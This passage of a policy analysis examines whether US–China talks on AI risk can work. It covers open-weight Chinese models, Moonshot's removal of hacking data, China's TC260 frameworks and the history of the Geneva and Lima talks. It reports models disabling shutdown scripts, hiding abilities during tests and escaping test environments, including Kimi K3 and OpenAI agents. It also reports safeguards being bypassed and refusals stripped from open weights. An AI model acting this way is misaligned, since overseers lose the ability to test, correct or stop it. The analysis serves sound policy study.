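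There is very little evidence directly comparing open models from the two countries. One of the few comparisons is a CAISI evaluation from November 2025, which included Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Kimi scored higher on one hacking benchmark (50.5 percent to 42.2) and lower on the other (40 percent to 49.5). These results don't show that the Chinese model is more dangerous. The evaluation did not cover refusals of dangerous requests, so the op-ed's point about willingness remains open.

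By the summer of 2026, the strongest open-weight models came from China. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) posted in November acknowledges that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. An equally capable open-weight model from an American company would create much the same opportunity for misuse.

Weak refusals are more of a Chinese problem, though Chinese developers differ. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attacks, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison, too, was between an open model and closed ones. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, that in a test of hacking skills, Alibaba's Qwen models declined some questions on safety grounds,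 while Moonshot's newest model declined none.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. It said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. But a company can screen and monitor only the requests that pass through its own servers, so these systems don't protect against misuse of copies run elsewhere.

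Any open-weight release brings this loss of control, whatever the developer's nationality. UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, bans and better filters, and that people with the weights can often undo the model's trained refusals easily. CAISI therefore treats its own refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

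The op-ed's example looks weaker in this light. Even if Kimi K2.5 had refused every request for help with a bioweapon, a skilled user could have removed the refusals from a downloaded copy, and Moonshot could not have prevented it. Refusals are still useful because they deter people without that skill and people who use the model through Moonshot's own service, but they offer little protection against the determined non-state actors who worry MacCarthy and Schonander most. The risk from those actors depends more on whether the model can provide useful information about making a weapon, which neither the op-ed nor the government evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured.

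Open release also has benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to their needs, and some kinds of safety research require access to the weights. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that he expects open models as strong as Kimi K3 to set off a boom in new businesses. He also observes that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies that control access to their models, and that open models this strong undermine that assumption.

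Secrecy is a better candidate for a specifically Chinese risk. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Z.ai at first kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. American laboratories have no general federal duty to disclose incidents either, but OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed several. Outsiders therefore know less about a Chinese model's behavior before anyone can download it, when a warning would be most useful.

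### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

If people can strip out refusals, a developer might instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

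Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. By Moonshot's count, the released model was also a little weaker than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 percent, so the company could argue that it was not giving attackers anything new.

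Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot built on an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it presumably kept whatever hacking knowledge Kimi K3 had. Moonshot thinks that better coding data made the model better at hacking in general, much as Anthropic had said of Mythos. Colville concludes that as long as coding ability keeps improving, filtering the data slows the growth of dangerous skills but doesn't stop it. Filtering might work better in biology, where a developer can leave out specialised knowledge without making the model a worse programmer, but Moonshot's experiment doesn't test that.

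Moonshot had taken a serious precaution, measured its effect and disclosed the result. According to Colville, it still published the weights in early November, even though the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis had already given the model the highest score of any open-weight model on its hacking benchmarks.

### Dialogue, pressure or both

People can accept that Chinese models are riskier without wanting to talk to China about it. The House Homeland Security Committee report compares the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment that American carriers installed and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. It warns that the risks are growing as the models become more capable. Its recommendations fall under five headings, none of which mentions talks with Beijing: build an American alternative, find out where Chinese models are running, share information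 about threats, penalize companies that illicitly extract capabilities from American models, and work with allies.

Much of this makes sense as a response to dependence on Chinese suppliers, but the op-ed raises a different problem. An American open-weight model could free a hospital from relying on Z.ai, but a criminal could still use GLM-5.3, or the American model if it were equally capable. Pressure might slow the next Chinese model, for example by limiting the chips or the outputs from American models available to train it, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

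It is also unclear how much pressure would be enough for Washington to feel safe. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up, even though evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, because they are responding to a fear of losing more than to the measurements. That fear has some basis, since the lag shortened in the hacking results. But a lead of several months has limited value for security if anyone can download the same ability once the lead ends.

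The case for dialogue is that decisions made in Beijing determine how much of this ability becomes freely available. Z.ai and Moonshot choose what to train on, whether to publish their models and how long to wait before doing so, and the Chinese government can influence all three choices. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher acknowledged at a conference in November that open release could amplify safety problems and said that the company was exploring limits on some capabilities. American experts could learn from Moonshot's filtering experiment, and Chinese experts could learn from the tests that CAISI and UK AISI run. Neither exchange would require the United States to drop its export controls, so the evidence supports both dialogue and pressure.

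It gives less support to the specific dialogue the op-ed proposes. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to compare methods of red teaming for biological and chemical weapons, and in July they advised both governments to leave open-source policy out of the talks. Better red teaming would help most if developers used the results to decide whether to publish a model's weights, because they can do very little about what the tests found once the weights are public.

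## Whether China was ready for the discussion

MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that China "might be ready" to talk. They cited Chinese guidance and regulation, which show that officials there recognised some risks from AI and had experience to share. This is much weaker evidence that the officials wanted to discuss those risks with Americans.

### The guidance

The op-ed doesn't name the guidance or the technical committee that issued it. The committee is almost certainly TC260, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, and the document is probably its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies,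 including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the framework, which is not binding.

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with countermeasures. TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep such material out of their training data. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in case humans lost control of a system. It also acknowledged that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer consider this a significant step because the government had generally just supported open-weight models. But the proposed remedy was limited to more assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to the models built on it.

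MacCarthy and Schonander call the guidance a "public and realistic assessment of Chinese AI model vulnerabilities" and credit Sheehan with the point. If they mean Framework 2.0, that description is too generous. The framework is a catalogue of what can go wrong with AI in general, and Sheehan and Singer do not describe it as an assessment of particular Chinese models.

It is still good evidence of what Chinese specialists believe, because TC260 seems to have written it mainly for readers at home. It came out during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly the week after, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. However, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that when he asked people involved what the passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy, they said the subject was on the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it". The dialogue the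 op-ed calls for is meant to build a common understanding, and it may work better with a government that hasn't made up its mind.

### The rules

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, are binding on companies. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, any model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry of algorithms before launch. TC260 has specified how developers should filter their training data and score the model's outputs. The China tech analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September that some duties also cover training, because regulators can inspect the data and the algorithms. However, the rules apply to companies that provide a service to the public in mainland China, and publishing a model's weights alone may not count as providing one. The rules are therefore weakest for open-weight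 models, which are the ones that worry MacCarthy and Schonander.

The rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning chatbots that behave like people, are also binding. Sheehan said they address addiction, effects on minors and psychosis. Regulators finalised them in April, but they took effect only in mid-July, according to a Chinese industry digest, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander are least precise about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They claim that China had updated its generative AI regulations to cover it. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, instead describes warnings from several agencies, dedicated standards, and safety assessments of the cloud platforms that host such agents. Chinese authorities had clearly reacted fast, but mostly without making new law.

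In May the CAC and two other government bodies issued joint guidelines on agents in general, which come closer to the op-ed's concerns. They call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to a Reuters article published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A fuller version in The Standard adds that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which was still unfinished in September.

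### What content control shows about the other risks

Most of China's binding rules concern what a model tells Chinese users and how it affects them. A chatbot can avoid every politically sensitive subject and still help someone make a pathogen. Chinese laboratories do little voluntary testing for extreme risks, and Sheehan suspects this is because they already have so many compliance obligations. American laboratories, which have few legal obligations, put a lot of energy into such testing.

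On the other hand, Chinese regulators can reuse their tools. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a flexible system of mandatory registration, testing and technical standards. Regulators built it to protect the state's control of information, then extended it to companion chatbots, agents and the labelling of AI-generated content. Julian Gewirtz, the former White House official, expects the state to treat AI companies as it treated internet companies. At first those companies could do much as they liked provided they censored, but the state later cracked down on the whole sector over financial, social and political risks. The content rules therefore show that Beijing could act quickly on catastrophic risks, but not that it had chosen to.

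Different ideas of what "AI safety" means could also get in the way of the talks. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track II meetings, reports that Chinese policymakers and industry people associate the term mainly with practical matters such as chip restrictions, model registration, content compliance and copyright. The Americans want to discuss models that deceive people or escape control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also urges caution. It names Sheehan among the Western researchers who see Chinese and Western views converging, and considers a safety pledge by Chinese technology companies an example of "imagined convergence". MacCarthy and Schonander expect China's regulatory experience to make for "substantive exchanges". It might, but those exchanges could be about subjects such as companion chatbots rather than the risks the Americans want to discuss.

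### Responses to Mythos and to the idea of talks

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, some prominent people in China already wanted official talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for a revival of the official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Shortly before the May summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on AI safety and likened precautions to testing the brakes before a drive. His remarks were friendlier than the foreign ministry's refusal to comment on May 7, but he did not commit his government to any particular subject.

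Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of how Chinese officials had reacted to Mythos. Some contacts told him that officials played it down as one more cyber problem, and others that it had shaken them and they wanted to talk. He thought Washington had put AI on the agenda, though he said this was not based on inside information. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of why managing AI had become a global issue, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the way to effective governance. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security, a more defensive response that does not require talks with other countries.

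Among the experts in Concordia AI's survey, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's CISS takes the position closest to the op-ed's. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, work on shared terms, and channels for reporting incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to start by extending the existing US–China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on red teaming, but says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as a pretext for restricting open-source models.

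These views are not government policy, and CISS staff can be expected to favour talks because CISS hosts the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue. These views still give some support to the op-ed's uncited claim that experts in both countries share a general understanding of the risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, similarly told Reuters that the experts "largely agree" on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

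The ranking could matter a great deal, since the op-ed proposes a dialogue mainly about non-state actors. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan offered what he called a half-baked theory that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists acquiring such weapons, because it sees terrorism as largely domestic and the United States as the main foreign threat. Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both thought he was wrong. Gewirtz attributed the relative lack of concern to assumptions about what AI adds to existing capabilities, and said those assumptions might be changing.

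Chinese scientists have voiced concern about the misuse of AI. At a meeting in London in mid-April, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua, joined Western colleagues in calling for countries to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that groups with limited skills could have some of a state's hacking methods within a year. Official and semi-official documents showed less concern. AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese arms control white paper mentioned the risk of AI combined with dual-use chemicals but no other misuse of AI for weapons or hacking. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans might lose control of advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

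### Suspicion of American motives

Geopolitechs lists several Chinese objections to the talks. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations or red-teaming would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies. This objection applies directly to the op-ed's main example. MacCarthy and Schonander propose only to compare methods, which is less intrusive than testing each other's models, but they would have to persuade Beijing of the difference. Other Chinese observers believe that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large, which would make an American invitation a sign of weakness.

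Much Chinese commentary took this view once the dialogue was agreed. Asia Times reported before the September summit in Washington that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, wrote of American "panic" over Chinese open models. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected only "toothless" clauses on risk management, because Washington would not give way on China's main concerns, access to technology and looser export controls. If Chen is right about Chinese priorities, keeping export controls out of the talks, as MacCarthy and Schonander later advised, would remove much of Beijing's reason to take part.

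The suspicion was loudest in mid-September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in an essay that also asked for tighter chip controls on China. A China Daily editorial, quoted by CNA, dismissed the calls by Amodei and other American AI leaders as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate over a slowdown wanted to contain China.

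In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue that Beijing's reaction was not a rejection of cooperation on safety, because the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China and hardly touched the merits of slowing down. Outside government they found scepticism about his motives and the feasibility of his plan, but in private some influential policy specialists expressed growing concern about frontier risks. China Daily complained partly about exclusion, objecting that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", which is an argument for talks. As a column in Jewish World Review puts it, China already takes the risks seriously, and the difficulty is to convince its officials that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back.

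### Framework 3.0

On September 14, the day the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which names several of the dangers American researchers had been warning about. In its first framework, in 2024, TC260 had said only that it could not rule out a future AI that gathered resources, copied itself and sought power. The new version cites industry reports that some of this behaviour had already begun. According to these reports, some models had disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. Others had hidden their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or had broken out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 adds that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should be alert to the possibility that it will move beyond human control.

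TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex hacking, Mythos's speciality, by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also admits that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can then repair all the copies. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, this admission fits the op-ed's reference to a realistic assessment better than what Sheehan and Singer found in Framework 2.0.

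Framework 3.0 does not show what Beijing thought in May, because by September there had been incidents to learn from, including a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents and Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment in August. President Xi had also said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Still, the framework suggests that MacCarthy and Schonander had judged the direction of Chinese thinking correctly.

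TC260's framework remains guidance. Zhao points out that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe. Guidance may still have some force in China. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that regulators can judge companies against the framework when supervising them. TC260 has also turned earlier guidance into standards within months, although the standards Sheehan and Singer mention as already in effect dealt with labelling AI-generated content.

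The framework shows what else a Chinese delegation might bring up. TC260 makes innovation the first priority and wants international cooperation to run through bodies such as the new World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Its list of safety risks includes flawed chips, vulnerable software components, and countries using export controls to cut off others' supplies. If American officials quoted the framework to open a conversation about deceptive models, their Chinese counterparts could cite it to put chips on the agenda.

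## What earlier US–China talks on AI achieved

Chinese officials have raised export controls in talks about AI risk before, in Geneva in May 2024. What people expect from a new meeting depends partly on why they think that one achieved so little. MacCarthy and Schonander write only one sentence about it, claiming that it focused on military applications and that unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University helped lay the groundwork. They are probably wrong about the military focus, and the influence of the unofficial talks is hard to prove.

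### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua's CISS held a session on AI at a conference in Beijing. Brookings then asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security, and they first met that October. Participants described the talks in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States and China?* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two sides hardly discussed the technology with each other. He feared that each would misread the other's military programmes and rush its own.

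Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense under President Biden, was leading the American team by the time of the webinar. CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese specialists. The two teams usually meet in third countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely.

In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't understand a certain failure and will deploy a system anyway, the Americans have a reason to skip precautions too, and vice versa. A memo showing that the other side understands the failure removes that reason. This is probably the best argument in the record for the kind of exchange the op-ed proposes, because it can work without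 either side promising anything.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, designed scenarios for the group, and later war games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. A typical game began with an accident, such as an AI-enabled weapon making a mistake during a conventional war, and she deliberately did not reveal which country had caused it. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and each side learned from the other's choices what the other feared most.

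The teams also built a glossary, because they kept finding that they meant different things by the same words. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva meeting, explains that they compared the definitions each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to write shared ones, and started with terms such as "autonomous weapons systems". By then they had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

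The participants continued to disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, did not believe current methods would lead to AGI, although his colleague Xiao Qian said experts in China were fiercely divided. Schneider noted that the US government had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for something comparable from China.

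Progress was slow. Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* describes the discussions up to 2024 as halting, and Xiao said that new American sanctions made the conversations harder. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, remembers meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden improvements (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026).

### The 2026 report on non-state actors

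The op-ed cites one product of the dialogue, a 2026 report it describes as being on "a common understanding" of the risks from non-state actors. The report is actually four separately signed essays, two by Americans and two by Chinese participants. Chan wrote the main essay in *AI risks from non-state actors*, and the other three respond to it.

Chan lists seven ways AI could help criminals and terrorists: cyberattacks, deepfakes, phishing, biological and chemical weapons, gathering data on targets, planning attacks, and autonomous weapons. He is especially worried about biology. AI design tools might help someone make a pathogen deadlier or easier to transmit, and a model without good safeguards could guide a non-expert through obtaining the materials and producing the pathogen.

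He makes three proposals. The first is a common set of safety guidelines for releasing models, to prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers pick whichever country's models are least restrictive. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. Finally, he suggests a hotline, partly because a terrorist could attack one country while making the other look responsible.

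These are close to the three measures that MacCarthy and Schonander take from Chan, which means much of their programme comes from the unofficial dialogue they praise. Common guidelines are hard to reconcile with their refusal to negotiate outcomes, because the parties would have to agree on what the guidelines say. The guidelines also would not end safety arbitrage while people can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards.

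Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese authors, broadly agrees with Chan but wants cooperation to deal with specific dangerous uses and stay out of politics. Qi says it should proceed in small steps, such as both countries adopting basic safeguards in parallel, and should not put broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. That last condition would rule out much of what Americans worried about Chinese open-weight models might want.

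Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese author, doubts that two countries are enough. Nuclear non-proliferation worked partly because governments could control scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap and already widespread. Zheng therefore wants the United Nations involved. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings says that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear facilities, and that countries have struggled to find a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

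None of the four authors offers new evidence of how much AI helps an attacker. Still, the essays are the op-ed's best support for its claim that experts in both countries share a "very general understanding" of the risks. The authors chose to join a dialogue, so they may be more agreeable than their colleagues at home.

### Woodside

The official talks began after the United States pressed for them. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was reluctant at first because it resented export controls and other American measures. He said it later decided that putting AI on the leaders' agenda had little downside.

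When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, they "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported only an agreement to establish the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer and that nobody had explained the talks' form or scope.

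The two governments had still not settled this six months later. The White House announced the Geneva meeting as an exchange of views on the risks of advanced AI systems. China's foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024)). That last item left Beijing room to raise export controls. Before the meeting, however, American officials told reporters that their technology protection policies, which include export controls, were "not up for negotiation" (Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024)).

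### Three accounts of Geneva

The delegations met on May 14, 2024. Each government published its own summary, and neither summary mentions a further meeting.

Neither government's summary of the talks mentions military applications. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI Risk and Safety* (2024) describes a discussion of how each country approaches AI safety and manages risk. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, covers AI's risks, global governance and the use of AI for economic and social development. Before the meeting, a senior American official declined to say that nuclear weapons would be a priority, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024).

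The official record does not support MacCarthy and Schonander's description of military AI as the focus of the Geneva talks, though the subject may well have come up. The Americans complained there about Chinese misuse of AI, and a US official had said beforehand that China's use of AI in its military, among other sectors, often undermined American security. MacCarthy and Schonander, who repeated the description in their July article, may have confused the Geneva agenda with that of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose organisers had urged the two governments to discuss military AI.

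In that article, MacCarthy and Schonander say the result was poor because the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials who steered the discussion toward politics and trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar account and adds that the Chinese wanted export controls lifted.

The official lists of participants show a mismatch between the leaders of the two delegations, but it is unclear whether the mismatch extended below them. The American leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, specialised in technology but held policy jobs. Their Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China's included the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the ministries for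 science and for industry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. Below the leaders, the lists name only institutions, so the Cyberspace Administration, for example, could have sent an engineer or someone from its international office.

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a third account, in which the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Chinese summary confirms the second part, reporting a "stern stance" on American restrictions. It also records that both sides recognised that AI poses risks. This does not really contradict the attendees, because an official can accept that AI is risky and still think losing control of it is a remote possibility.

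Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, thought the Chinese were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so extreme risks seemed abstract to them. Lu's scepticism in the Brookings webinar fits this explanation. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in AGI as it claimed.

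The newspaper also describes a large American delegation whose high hopes were not met. Officials had been more cautious in public, telling reporters the week before that they expected only to exchange initial thoughts, with no joint statement or other "deliverables", according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024).

How to plan another meeting depends on which explanation is right. If the Chinese delegates lacked expertise, Beijing could send engineers next time. But if they were instructed to contest export controls, engineers with the same instructions would have done much the same. The announcements before the meeting support the second explanation, because the two governments were already describing different agendas. Hass, who calls the talks "shambolic", also blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the meeting's purpose.

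Washington tried to keep export controls out of the talks in 2024, and Beijing raised them anyway. This is a problem for MacCarthy and Schonander's July advice to leave them out. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote a week after the Geneva talks that AI could not be completely separated from the rest of the relationship. Perhaps the best the Americans can hope for is that the Chinese delegates make their complaint about the controls and then move on to the technical discussion.

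### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Dawn. This statement is the most concrete result of the period, but the op-ed doesn't mention it.

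The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. A government could keep to it and still let AI interpret the radar data a president relies on when deciding to launch. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

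MacCarthy and Schonander argued in July that neither country had made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each favored human control for its own reasons, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. They offer this as a model for what a dialogue might produce.

Their description fits the United States, which had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, that China's military had not done the same. The State Department had been pressing Beijing to match the American position. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before. One reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to endorse a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches,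 and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan answered that the two sides had reached this agreement since Woodside, and left the reporter to "fill in the gaps" (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024)).

A year of diplomacy seems to have changed what China was willing to say in public, but there is no evidence that it changed its plans. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear decisions to AI, and Scharre had called human control a "low bar" for agreement. Zheng, in the 2026 report, calls the result "largely symbolic".

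A public commitment still has some value, because others can hold China to it and ask more countries to make the same pledge. But it is only a partial precedent for the op-ed's proposal. Neither side made a concession in return, which fits the op-ed's approach. However, political leaders and their advisers reached a specific outcome, while the op-ed asks for a meeting of technical experts with no outcomes to negotiate. The closest official precedent for such a meeting is the Geneva talks.

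### The lapse

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance the next administration would build on the statement. He urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the dialogue, but he told the Los Angeles Times that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Their apparent lack of interest explains only part of the lapse, since the Biden administration held no second round in the eight months it had left after Geneva.

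Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and both sides said they would continue to advance cooperation on AI, according to Sun. No official dialogue followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (September 2026) called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams did hold three more rounds of their own talks between January 2025 and June 2026.

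### Whether the unofficial talks led to official results

Kahl told the webinar audience that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle on which his group had found agreement. The group could have had some influence, since Brookings had published the group's view on nuclear weapons months before Lima. But the American government had held that view since 2022 and was already asking China to adopt it, so the dialogue's most plausible contribution was to show officials in Beijing that their own specialists found the principle acceptable.

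Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary with the progress on nuclear weapons. That is hard to believe, because the teams published the glossary only three months before the Lima meeting, and US officials had been pressing the point since before the Geneva talks.

Most of the people who credit the dialogue took part in it or funded it. Gewirtz mentions only officials in his account of how AI reached the leaders' agenda, but this omission does not prove that unofficial talks had no effect. David Edelman, another American participant, sees governments' "total deniability" about the results as an advantage of such talks. It lets people explore ideas that officials can't yet take up, but it also means that a government that uses one has little reason to admit where it came from.

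The claim that the dialogue laid the groundwork for Geneva is even weaker. By 2024 its members had spent years learning to exchange papers in advance, check what each side meant by its terms and agree on the purpose of a meeting. If the governments had copied those habits, they would probably have discovered before May 14 that they wanted to discuss different things.

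## How a dialogue without negotiation would work

MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to settle beforehand who will attend and what they will discuss, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. They wrote only a few sentences about this in the op-ed, but described how the dialogue should run in a Brookings article on July 14, after Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold one.

### The proposal step by step

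Technical specialists from the main agencies on each side would meet regularly and keep in touch between meetings. Senior politicians might come too. According to one rumour, Beijing was thinking of sending Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party. If he comes, MacCarthy and Schonander want Washington to send someone of similar authority. They want it to bring its experts whether or not he does.

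Beijing may find it harder than Washington to supply the "government technical experts" that MacCarthy and Schonander asked for in May. The United States has CAISI. China had no official national equivalent in January 2025, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), although several Chinese institutions did similar work. Knight and Singer would therefore draw on a network that includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, whose researchers are close to the government but not in it. Much American expertise is also outside government, in AI companies. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, suggests in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Washington invite public comments on the agenda, as it did for a planned US–China trade board.

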